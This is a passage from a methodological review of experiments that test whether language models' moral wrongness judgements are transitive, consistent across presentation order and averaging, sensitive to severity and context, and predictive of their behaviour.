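The inequality for mixtures is not a complete test for seven acts. The researchers therefore listed all 5,040 rankings and used a computer to search for weights adding up to 1 that reproduce all 21 probabilities. A set of probabilities fails if no such weights exist.

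### How many sets had an order

This table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed. The last column counts the circular triples of acts, out of 420 triples per model:

| | One ranking, at least 50% | One ranking, at least 90% | Mixture of rankings | Circular triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
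| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 39 of 2,100 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' orderings are partial and unstable, but 36 of 60 is far more than chance would give. There are 2,097,152 ways to pick the worse act in each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them follow a ranking, so a judge who tossed a coin for every pair would pass 0.24 per cent of the time.

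Most of the failures were also small. In 15 of the 24 sets without a ranking, only one triple was circular. The other four acts in those sets had a definite rank, and reversing one choice within the triple would give a complete ranking.

One cycle looks more robust than the rest. In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both had a cycle among the same three acts, in both presentation orders. The acts were a staff member talking over a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general saying he would never buy an American product. Position bias is unlikely to explain a cycle that appears in both orders. But if a model finds the three acts about equally wrong, probabilities as close to even as 0.51 are enough to produce a cycle.

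The 90 per cent test depends on temperature, which was 1 in this experiment. At a temperature of 0.5, a probability of 0.75 would become 0.90, so more sets would pass. DeepSeek's score of 0 out of 12 therefore shows only that its choices were not decisive at a temperature of 1.

The mixture test is strictest for models that are nearly certain. If a model picks A over B 99 per cent of the time and B over C 99 per cent of the time, it must pick A over C at least 98 per cent of the time to pass. A model that does so 95 per cent of the time fails, although it passes the 90 per cent test. At least two of GPT-5.2's sets passed the 90 per cent test but failed the mixture test. First-token probabilities have no sampling error, so even a tiny shortfall counts as a failure. The results list only passes and failures, not the size of each shortfall, so some of the 47 failures may be too small to matter.

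People seem to do much better than AI models. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, all 28 participants passed the mixture test, and a statistical comparison favoured the mixture over a single ranking. But the comparison is uneven, because a person failed only if their choices departed from the mixture model by more than chance would explain. According to Wasson and colleagues, the human study also pooled answers across items, which can hide inconsistencies.

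### When the acts swap places

A model's judgement of which act is worse shouldn't depend on which comes first in the prompt. Swapping the order of the acts changed either the ranking or the list of circular triples in 26 of the 30 combinations of five models and six blocks. In eight, it changed whether the model's judgements formed a ranking at all.

The figure of 26 combines very different kinds of change. In GPT-5.2's first block, swapping the acts only reversed the fifth and sixth places in the ranking. In Llama's fifth block, it turned the ranking almost upside down:

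| | Worst | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | sanctity | physical care | liberty | fairness | authority | emotional care | loyalty |
| Swapped order | loyalty | authority | emotional care | fairness | liberty | physical care | sanctity |

When the acts swapped places, Llama chose a different act in 20 of the 21 pairs, all except authority and emotional care. It decided those 20 pairs by position, since it picked the same position both times. Both sets still count among the 36 that passed.

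Both presentation orders gave a ranking in 14 cases, and the published rankings show how many of the 21 choices flipped between the two orders in each case. At most three flipped in the nine cases from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, while between 17 and 20 flipped in the five from Llama, Gemini and Grok. These five cases account for ten of the 36 passing sets, so position determined most of the choices in more than a quarter of the passing sets.

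A model that chooses by position can still produce a perfectly transitive ranking if all the pairs come from one fixed list. Suppose the act higher on the list always appears first. A model that always answers "1" then ranks the top act as worse than all the others, the second as worse than all those below it, and so on. Its ranking matches the list, and swapping the acts within each pair reverses it. The near-reversals in the results are consistent with this pattern.

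An experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing at random, for each pair, which act comes first. A model that answers by position would then almost always fail the tests, because its choices between acts would be random. The experimenter can also average the log-odds from the two presentation orders within each block, which removes a constant bias, and run the tests on the averages. Wasson and colleagues have published all their probabilities, so anyone could do this without new prompts.

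### How averaging creates an order

Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before looking for a pattern. To see what this does, Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets into one. The probability for physical care over loyalty, for example, became the mean of 12 probabilities. The averaged data passed both the 50 per cent test and the mixture test for all five models except Llama. The averaged rankings for those four models all had physical care first and loyalty last. Averaging changed the result most for Gemini, whose averaged data fit a mixture although none of its 12 separate sets did.

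A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an experimenter asks about three acts in two different settings:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First setting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | none |
| Second setting | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 | none |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | A, B, C |

In the first setting, the judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A. In the second, the cycle runs the other way. A mixture of orderings cannot explain the choices in either setting. In the first, it would require the judge to pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Averaging the two settings removes the cycle and lowers the required rate for A over C to 25 per cent. The average therefore passes both tests, but it produces a ranking that the judge used in neither setting.

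Averaging tends to pull probabilities towards 0.5, where a mixture of rankings allows almost any pattern. If several sets each fit a mixture, their average does too, since the average of several mixtures is another mixture. But two sets can each follow a single ranking and still have a circular average, as an example from Wasson and colleagues shows. Llama's averaged data had 11 circular triples, although none of its separate sets had more than five.

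For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match their ranking for any single set of acts. (The paper's text lists GPT-5.2 instead of Gemini, but in its table GPT-5.2's averaged ranking appears in both versions of the fourth block.) Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artefact because averaging creates the appearance of a stable moral hierarchy that the model doesn't apply to any particular set of acts.

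That conclusion is probably too strong. With 5,040 possible rankings, an exact match is a demanding standard, and the averaged rankings of DeepSeek and Grok each differ from one of that model's separate rankings only by a swap of two neighbours. The averaging combined the two presentation orders, which is usually a good idea because it cancels much of the position bias. It also combined the six blocks, which is more doubtful because it mixes judgements about different acts. The results don't show how much each step contributed to the new rankings.

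Severity offers another explanation for the agreement between the models. Within a block, the average human ratings of the seven acts differ by between 0.9 and 1.4 points on a five-point scale, and the loyalty scene always has the lowest. These are the average ratings over all six blocks, compared with the averaged ranking that GPT-5.2 and Gemini share:

| Principle | Average human rating | Human rank | GPT-5.2 and Gemini |
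|---|---|---|---|
| Physical care | 3.15 | 1 | 1 |
| Sanctity | 3.13 | 2 | 2 |
| Emotional care | 3.00 | 3 | 5 |
| Fairness | 2.97 | 4 | 4 |
| Liberty | 2.65 | 5 | 3 |
| Authority | 2.50 | 6 | 6 |
| Loyalty | 2.10 | 7 | 7 |

The two lists differ only in the positions of emotional care and liberty. So the models may agree with people about which of these scenes are worse, without giving loyalty less weight than care in general. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that severity could affect the rankings. Severity matters less for the transitivity tests, which check only whether a set of probabilities has an order. If anything, acts that differ more in severity should be easier to rank.

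### An earlier benchmark with gambles

Members of the same group had tested models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families in February 2025. Song and colleagues asked ten models to choose between gambles, such as a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 and an 8 in 24 chance of winning $4.75. They used five sets of five gambles from experiments on transitivity in people and wrote each question in six formats, for example with the chances as fractions or as percentages. They gave every model each pair of gambles in both orders with ten random seeds, which produced 60,000 choices.

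Because the choices were sampled, the researchers needed a test that allows for chance. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two statistical models predict the data. The first model allowed only choice probabilities that satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, or only those that fit a mixture of orderings, depending on the test. The second allowed any probabilities. A Bayes factor above 3.16 counted as substantial evidence for transitivity, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

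Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors were evidence against transitivity. Ten concerned the mixture and one concerned the weak condition. Seven came from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 came from the format with percentages and dollar signs. All 11 came from models that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or for following instructions, and none from the base models without this fine-tuning. Song and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes answers more variable.

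Pooling may partly explain the good results. Before the analysis, the researchers combined the answers from both presentation orders, so each pair had 20 answers. A model that always chose the gamble shown first would pick each gamble in a pair ten times out of 20, and a mixture of orderings fits such data very well. For five options, only about 5 per cent of all possible sets of choice probabilities fit a mixture. An analyst who initially treated all the sets as equally likely would, after seeing ten out of 20 for every pair, assign a probability of about 95 per cent to the sets that fit. The Bayes factor is the ratio of these two percentages, about 19, which would count as strong evidence for transitivity even though the model ignored the content of the gambles.

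A model can fail the mixture test only if some of its choices are fairly decisive, because probabilities close to 0.5 always fit. Another possible explanation for the difference between base and fine-tuned models is therefore that the base models passed because their pooled choices were closer to even.

In addition, the benchmark counted a failure only when there was substantial evidence of one, whereas the later moral experiment counted any departure from transitivity, however small. The rise from almost no failures in 2025 to many in 2026 therefore doesn't show that models became less consistent, or that they are less consistent about morality than about money.

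### Whether models hold several orderings

Chawla and colleagues tested for violations of the strong condition and then examined whether several orderings could explain them. They used 50 descriptions of people from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on whom a self-driving car should spare when a collision is unavoidable. They asked seven open-weight models which of two people, such as an athlete and an executive, should be sacrificed. The researchers repeated each question several times, using four wordings of the prompt and both presentation orders. Because the questions are about whom to sacrifice, the results may not carry over to judgements of which of two acts is worse.

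They measured violations by the average shortfall. Suppose a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time, B over C 80 per cent and A over C 65 per cent. Strong transitivity requires at least 80 per cent for A over C, so the shortfall is 0.15. Random variation in a limited number of answers also produces shortfalls, even for a judge with a single score for each person. To estimate how large these would be, the researchers proceeded in three steps:

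1. They gave each person a score, which was the average share of comparisons in which the model chose to sacrifice that person.
2. They fitted the rising curve that best converts the difference between two scores into a choice probability, without assuming the Bradley-Terry or the Thurstone shape.
3. They used the curve to simulate 1,000 data sets with as many answers per pair as the real one, and calculated the average shortfall in each.

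The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every test. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Pooling the four prompts could cause such violations, since a model might use different scores with each prompt. The researchers therefore repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of prompt and presentation order, and the excess remained in all of them. But position bias can produce an excess when the presentation order is fixed. Suppose a single set of scores puts A 0.2 above B and B 0.2 above C in log-odds, and being presented first adds 1. If C comes before A and B, and A comes before B, the model picks C over A with a probability of 0.65, A over B with 0.77 and C over B with 0.69. The last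 probability violates strong transitivity, which requires it to be at least 0.77.

Averaging over both presentation orders removes this kind of violation. The pooled data include both orders, but they also combine the prompts. Testing each prompt separately, with results averaged over both orders, would rule out both explanations.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five orderings, each with its own Bradley-Terry values and its own rate of random answers. They summarised the result as an effective number of orderings, which is 2 if two orderings are equally common and about 1.4 if one of them accounts for 90 per cent of the choices. The excess shortfall in this table is the median over the eight combinations of prompt and order:

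| | Effective number of orderings | Excess shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 0.078 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 0.026 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 0.086 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 (unreliable fit) | 0.039 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 0.092 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 0.086 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 0.033 |

In the table, models with more orderings don't tend to have a larger excess, though they should if several orderings caused the violations. Gemma 4 31B has only one ordering but still breaks the strong condition more often than a single score allows, so its violations must have another cause. DeepSeek-R1 14B uses almost all the orderings the method permits, so a handful of orderings may not describe it well either.

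Chawla and colleagues tested the mixture by leaving out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitting the mixture and a single Bradley-Terry scale to the rest, and predicting the left-out choices. The mixture matched or beat the single scale in most cases, and the Moral Machine was one of the two tasks with the largest gains. This is good evidence that one Bradley-Terry scale isn't enough to describe these models' judgements, but weaker evidence for several orderings, because the comparison didn't include a Thurstone scale on which some people are harder to judge than others. They acknowledge that their method can't separate multiple orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

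Multiple orderings in a model's moral judgements could come from confusion about particular people or acts rather than from different moral outlooks. When the same models compared the populations of US cities, four of the seven also appeared to have more than one ordering. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as confusion about particular cities.

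The orderings are easier to interpret in the human data, which come from many people. The main ordering, with 59 per cent of the weight, favours children and pregnant women. The second, with 26 per cent, favours doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the first, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

### Two meanings of "random utility"

The results on mixtures seem to conflict because two groups define "random utility model" differently. Chawla and colleagues reject "random utility models" and propose a mixture of orderings instead, which Wasson and colleagues call a "general random utility model". Chawla's group uses the term for models that give each item a fixed score and add independent noise with the same distribution for every item. Wasson's broader definition lets the items' momentary values vary in any way, including together,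 so it also covers Thurstone scales with unequal spreads.

The mixture that Chawla's group proposes is a special case of a mixture of rankings. Each of its Bradley-Terry scales is equivalent to a mixture of rankings, and so is a coin toss, which is an equal mixture of any ranking and its reverse. The proposed model therefore can't exactly reproduce a set of probabilities that fails Wasson's test, however many orderings the model has. So the 47 failures in 60 sets would count against the theory of several orderings if they were large.

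They may still be compatible with the theory. The sets that failed each came from one presentation order, with any position bias left in, whereas Chawla's group fitted their mixture to data pooled over both orders and all four prompts. As the averaging example shows, pooling can make circular choices look like a mixture. Running the 5,040-ranking test on each prompt separately, with the presentation orders balanced, would test more fairly whether the orderings exist within a single prompt. The number of rankings grows so fast that, with 50 people, an experimenter would have to use subsets of about seven at a time.

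### Why cycles can be rare and failures frequent

Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices of the largest models formed a cycle in fewer than 1 per cent of random triples of outcomes. In the test on moral scenes, 24 of 60 sets failed because of cycles, but only 39 of the 2,100 triples, or 1.9 per cent, were circular. The rate for GPT-5.2 was 0.5 per cent. The results of the two experiments differ much less than their headline figures suggest, because the first figure is a share of triples and the second is a share of whole sets.

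A set fails if it contains even one cycle, and larger sets have more chances to fail. If 1 per cent of triples were circular, and each triple were independent of the others, the results would be:

| Acts in the set | Triples | Chance that the set has no cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 99% |
| 5 | 10 | 90% |
| 7 | 35 | 70% |
| 20 | 1,140 | about 1 in 95,000 |

Real cycles tend to occur together because triples share pairs, so these figures are only a guide. At a rate of 1.9 per cent, the same calculation predicts that 48 per cent of seven-act sets will fail, and 40 per cent did. A list of 500 outcomes has more than 20 million triples, so even a very low rate of cycles would rule out a perfect ranking. Any report that a model passed or failed should therefore include the share of circular triples.

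The choice of items also matters, because acts from one severity block are much harder to tell apart than a kayak and an asteroid strike. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both presentation orders, which removes some cycles that position bias would cause.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, confirm that position bias matters. They had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer, or which of two work tasks to do, and then carry out the choice. More capable models had fewer cycles when choosing between questions (a correlation of −0.67). Models that strongly favoured one position were more likely to have cycles. Excluding these models weakened the correlation to −0.60 for the questions and −0.25 for the work tasks, and the latter could be due to chance.

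Wang and colleagues argue that a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause, so they prefer the results that include every model. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know how a model will behave. For a wrongness scale, however, the cause matters, because an experimenter can often correct for position bias by balancing the presentation orders, but this will not remove a cycle like the one GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek showed with the mayor's speech, the insult and the general.

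These choices between tasks are also some of the best available evidence on the effect of reasoning. Nine of the 20 models always reasoned before answering and two chose when to reason, whereas all five models in the test on moral scenes answered immediately. Most of the strongest models also reasoned, so the effects of capability and reasoning are hard to separate. It is therefore unclear whether reasoning would make moral choices more orderly or only make each run more decisive.

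The test on moral scenes didn't cover Claude or the newest models, but it could be extended to them by sampling answers instead of using token probabilities. Each model needs 252 prompts, so sampling 25 answers to each prompt would take 6,300 answers per model. The analysis would then have to allow for chance, as the benchmark with gambles did, which would also make the models' results more comparable with people's.

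## Tests that vary severity, numbers and context

Transitivity tests check whether a model's choices rank a set of acts consistently, without assuming which ranking is right. An experimenter can also make an act clearly worse, for example by adding victims, and check whether the model judges it to be worse.

### Ladders of seven steps

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a large test of this kind, using outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' experiment. They picked outcomes with a property they could strengthen or weaken, such as the depth of a recession. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome, which made a seven-step scale with the original in the middle.

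A second model, GPT-5.5, checked each ladder by comparing its steps in pairs, looking for flaws in each step and ranking all seven steps. Ajayi and colleagues kept the 100 of 146 ladders that passed every check. The models they then tested also agreed with the ladders, preferring the better of two steps from the same ladder in an average of 97.3 per cent of direct comparisons.

In the main experiment, each model compared every step with 30 fixed statements about other topics. It judged each pair 20 times at temperature 0, ten times in each presentation order. For each ladder and comparison statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates, which are the shares of trials in which the model preferred the ladder's outcome. The curve satisfies strict monotonicity if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. Ajayi and colleagues give two examples:

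| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The second curve fails because the model picks step 5 slightly less often than step 4 against the same statement. If the model usually picks step 5 over step 4 when it compares them directly, strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick step 5 over the statement at least as often as it picks step 4 over the statement, so any dip is a violation.

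Each model produced 3,000 curves. On average, 59.5 per cent passed. The pass rate ranged from 10.1 per cent for GLM-4.5, a base model, to 80.1 per cent for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are.

### Small dips and flat curves

A single small dip fails a whole curve, and each curve has six places where the win rate could fall. If dips were independent, a pass rate of 59.5 per cent would mean a dip at only about one place in twelve. Similarly, a single circular triple makes a set of seven acts fail a transitivity test, so sets often fail even though few of their triples are circular.

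Ajayi and colleagues anticipated this objection and added three looser measures:

- Isotonic regression finds the closest curve without any dips and measures how much of the variation in the win rates it explains. For the failing example, it replaces 0.50 and 0.48 with 0.49 twice and explains 99.96 per cent of the variation. The average across models was 93 per cent.
- The Jonckheere–Terpstra test checks whether the model's choices show a statistically reliable trend along the ladder. They did in 77.2 per cent of curves.
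- A regression used the step number and the comparison statement to predict choices left out of the fit. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's outcome and one in which it didn't, the regression gave the first a higher probability 91.8 per cent of the time. With the step numbers shuffled, the figure was 66.4 per cent.

The models therefore respond to the steps, and most of the variation in their choices goes in one direction. The strict score shows that they don't preserve the full order, but not how serious the failures are. A fall from 0.90 to 0.85 is a change of one answer in 20, which a Thurstone scale with unequal spreads could produce, whereas a fall from 0.75 to 0.25 reverses the preference and creates a cycle. Counting only the falls that cross 0.5 would isolate the serious failures.

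Temperature 0 can also exaggerate the dips. A model that answers immediately will give nearly the same answer in all ten repeats, so most of its win rates should be close to 0, 0.5 or 1. A slight change in the underlying probability can flip the answer in one presentation order and lower the win rate from 1 to 0.5. First-token probabilities would show how small the change was.

The strict test has the opposite problem with flat curves. If a model prefers the comparison statement to all seven steps every time, the win rates are all zero and the curve passes. Such answers can be coherent, since the statement may describe something much more important, but they don't show whether the model keeps the steps in order. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest strict score, 80.1 per cent, but also the lowest share of curves with a reliable trend, 58.0 per cent. At least 22 per cent of its curves must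 therefore have passed without a reliable trend.

Counting only the curves with a trend would be fairer. From the published totals, we can only work out a range for this score, which is 66 to 100 per cent for Opus 4.6 with reasoning and 13 to 29 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning. Flat curves therefore can't explain the whole difference between these two models.

### Model size and reasoning

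Mazeika and colleagues had found that larger models have more consistent preferences. The strict scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family don't follow this pattern:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Mini does better than Standard in both columns, and Nano with reasoning does better than Standard without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size. They suggest that distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may even make the small model more coherent.

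The evidence that reasoning raises scores is weaker outside the GPT-5.4 family. Reasoning raised the score of Opus 4.6 by only four points and that of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super by two, and it lowered the score of the hybrid version of GLM-4.5 from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a reliable trend in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of their gains may come from flatter curves. Judging from the published totals, flatter curves can't explain all of Nano's gain, but they might explain all of Mini's or Standard's.

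Ajayi and colleagues also found that the models did worst on the topics of religion and personal freedom, perhaps because their training data contain disagreement about both. But the set includes only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom, so these scores may reflect a few unusual ladders.

The ladders describe good and bad states of the world, not wrong acts, and 29 of the 100 concern US politics. The method would be easy to adapt to measure wrongness. For example, a ladder for assault could run from a shove to a beating that breaks bones, with thefts and lies as the comparison acts.

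### Numbers of lives and sums of money

Cases that differ only in the number of lives saved are easy to rank, because saving more is better than saving fewer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a test of this ranking in seven models, using Thurstone utilities for saving different numbers of people or animals. Within each religion, nationality or species, utility almost always rose with the number saved, and the average rank correlation between the two was 0.9998.

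This is strong evidence that the models get the order right, but a rank correlation doesn't measure the distances between outcomes. In Qwen3.6 Plus, for example, the utilities of saving one, two and 60 cockroaches were −2.49, −2.13 and −1.94. Going from one to two added nearly twice as much utility as going from two to 60. On the logarithmic curve that Mazeika and colleagues used for exchange rates, the second step would add about five times as much as the first. But the spacing at the bottom of the scale is uncertain, because the model prefers the alternative in most comparisons involving these outcomes.

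Another approach is to look at how models represent numbers internally. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference that people can notice is a constant fraction of the magnitude. Someone who can just tell 110 grams from 100 could just tell about 1,100 grams from 1,000. A logarithmic representation would produce this pattern, because it puts pairs of numbers with the same ratio the same distance apart. If a model judged harm in the same way, going from one victim to ten would add as much wrongness as going from ten to 100.

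*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* compares the internal states of small models as they process numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the best-fitting layers of Llama 3 8B, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in the distances between these states. Ordinary differences explained 14 to 32 per cent. Training data may be the reason, since small numbers are much more common in text than large ones.

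The models' answers only partly matched this representation. When Llama compared quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", its accuracy rose from 75 per cent for quantities 5 per cent apart to 89 per cent when one was three times the other. It could reliably distinguish quantities that differed by about 20 per cent, which is within the human range, although the estimate is imprecise. Mistral 7B had a similar representation, but its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference. When the quantities were written in ordinary digits, Llama was right 99.9 per cent of the time. A model can therefore represent 100 and 101 as almost the same and still answer correctly that 101 deaths are more than 100.

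Marks and Vollberg's results also count against a fixed link between the representation and the judgement. If a logarithmic representation of money determined how models rate gains and losses, the ratings should be compressed in every format. Yet the compression almost disappeared when the two main models saw all the sums in one list. In a third format, the models rated the sums one at a time but could see their own earlier ratings, and the exponent of the rating curve fell in between. A second experiment, with percentage changes in a share price, gave the same pattern:

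| What the model could see | Exponent, sums of money | Exponent, share prices |
|---|---|---|
| One item | 0.16–0.20 | 0.26–0.43 |
| One item and its earlier ratings | 0.34–0.56 | 0.52–0.68 |
| All items in one list | 0.87–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |

Such ratings fail one part of scale invariance because they depend on which other items are shown. Repeated runs also varied more when the model could see earlier ratings. In some runs the curve was nearly straight, and in others even small sums got extreme ratings. In an experiment that varies the number of victims, the size of the effect is therefore likely to depend on whether the model sees the other cases.

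### Magnitude estimation with language models

No published experiment appears to have used magnitude estimation to measure how wrong a language model judges acts to be. The closest work on another kind of judgement concerns grammar. Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, gave a version of ChatGPT from February 2023 three tasks that people had already done with the same 2,355 sentences:

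| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Score a sentence against a reference sentence set at 100 | correlation of 0.69 with people's scores |
| Rate a sentence from 1 to 7 | correlation of 0.72 with people's ratings |
| Choose the more grammatical of two sentences | 88% correct, compared with 89% for people |

Magnitude estimation did about as well as ordinary ratings, but with it ChatGPT separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences less sharply than people did. The gap between the average scores for the two kinds of sentence was 0.91 standard deviations for ChatGPT and 1.06 for people. On the seven-point scale, the gaps were nearly identical, at 1.12 and 1.13.

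These results don't show whether the numbers had meaningful ratios. Qiu and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to go above 100 for a better sentence and below 100 for a worse one, but didn't explain that 200 should mean twice as acceptable. They then standardised the scores, which removes the zero point and with it any information about ratios. They also used only one reference sentence and one modulus, so they couldn't test scale invariance.

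High correlations can also hide large differences in the size of effects. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' and people's judgements of what a way of speaking conveys socially. The models reproduced the direction of every effect found in people, but Google's Gemini greatly exaggerated the effects' size.

*A Stevens's Power Law Check-up* reports a newer experiment that used magnitude estimation in a form closer to Stevens's. GPT-5.5 saw an image such as a line, chose a number for it, and then gave a second image a proportional number. The exponents for length, area, angle and the number of lines in a texture were all between 0.985 and 1.001, so doubling the quantity almost exactly doubled the model's number. For lightness and the number of spikes on a shape, the exponent was about 0.88. A current model can therefore produce consistent ratios for at least some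 quantities.

The colour scales gave a less expected result, as GPT-5.5's numbers tended to fall when the value represented by the colour rose. The model saw single patches of colour without a legend. On the grey scale, for example, darker patches stood for higher values, but the model gave lighter patches higher numbers. A follow-up test suggested that it was reporting the grey level, which is 255 for white. Its answers were orderly, but they measured a different quantity from the one the experimenters intended.

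The same could happen with wrongness. When asked how wrong acts are, a model might instead give consistent ratios for how illegal or shocking they are. Repeating the questions with a new modulus wouldn't reveal this.

GPT-5.5 also gave the reference image a value of zero in 21 trials, mostly with colours, which made it impossible to calculate a ratio. Setting the modulus in the prompt would avoid this.

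### Changes of context

A change in a model's judgement isn't always a fault. Stealing medicine for a dying child may be less wrong than stealing it to sell, so a good wrongness scale should give the two acts different values. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how much such details matter to 22 models. They used 302 dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then added one of three details:

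- the benefit of breaking the rule, for example that it prevents a greater loss of life
- a vivid description of suffering, such as terrified screams
- a personal tie, for example by making the hostages "your family"

Each model answered every version 60 times, with three forms of the question and both orders of the options, so a preference for one label or position shouldn't explain the results. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, the stated benefit had the largest effect on the models. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, a personal tie had the largest effect (12 points) and the stated benefit the smallest (8 points).

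Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily respond to the details as people did. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation between a model's shifts and people's has to reach about 0.45 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the correlations Sauter and Schirmer list for the best-matching models are lower, so the survey is too small to show which model responds most like people.

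Sauter and Schirmer also found that models which rarely broke the rule in the original dilemmas shifted by about as many percentage points as less decided models. They conclude that sensitivity to context doesn't depend on how firmly a model follows the rules, but this conclusion depends on measuring the shifts in percentage points. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent is 0.41 in log-odds, while a rise from 5 to 15 per cent is 1.21. On a Bradley-Terry scale, which uses log-odds, the firmer model would have moved about three times as far.

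Some context should matter much less, or not at all. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rated how wrong various acts are after a prompt that assigned a role. Ratings of severe acts such as killing changed little, but some roles made GPT-4.1 mini rate breaking the law as much less wrong, which widened the gap between the two. Judgements of severe acts may be less stable than these ratings suggest, because ratings near the top of a scale have little room to move. Comparing severe acts in pairs under each role would show whether the roles affect those judgements too.

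### From judgements to behaviour

A wrongness scale would be more useful if it also predicted what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether a model's preferences between outcomes predict its behaviour. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a supposed competition. Each model was promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. A panel of three other models, which did not see the promise, then compared a text written for a top-third outcome with one written for a bottom-third outcome.

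If the rankings motivated the models, the higher-ranked outcomes should have led to better texts. But these texts won only 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, which is consistent with chance. Larger differences in utility didn't raise the win rate, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. Texts written after a direct appeal for strong effort won 76.8 per cent of the time, so the panel could detect better work.

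The result shows that a model's ranking of outcomes doesn't predict how hard it works for them, but it doesn't show whether the ranking predicts which action the model chooses. In three of the four topics, both outcomes were good, such as saving one person or saving 1,000. A model that works equally carefully for any decent cause would show no effect, even if it would always choose to save the 1,000.

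Harmful outcomes did make a difference. When winning would fund something harmful, the texts won only 40.5 per cent of the time against texts written with no outcome at stake. The experimenters chose causes that models had probably learned to reject in training, so this doesn't show that the models' own rankings had any effect. But an experimenter could use a similar design to test a wrongness scale, by varying the cause from slightly to extremely wrong and checking whether text quality falls as the scale value rises.

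Ratings can fail to predict choices even within one task. When each sum of money had its own prompt, the models in Marks and Vollberg's study usually rated winning it as more intense than losing it. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated small gains at 0.76 of the maximum and small losses at 0.19 of the maximum in the other direction. A model that chose by these ratings would gamble too often, but the imbalance largely disappeared when the models chose between a gamble and a sure amount. For the two models studied in most detail, ratings generally predicted choices no better than the amounts of money alone did.

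*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) comes closer to measuring wrongness. Six models considered someone who witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary at one of four levels of severity. The assaults ranged from a shove in a hallway to a beating that causes fractures. The offender was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. The models said whether it is right to report the crime and whether people report it, and they also answered the question "Do you report it?"

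For all three questions, the models answered yes more often as the crime became more severe and less often as the offender became closer to the witness. On average, they answered that reporting is right, and that they would do it, in more than 90 per cent of cases. They predicted that people would report in only about half. Their stated decisions were therefore closer to their answers about what is right than to their predictions of what people would do.

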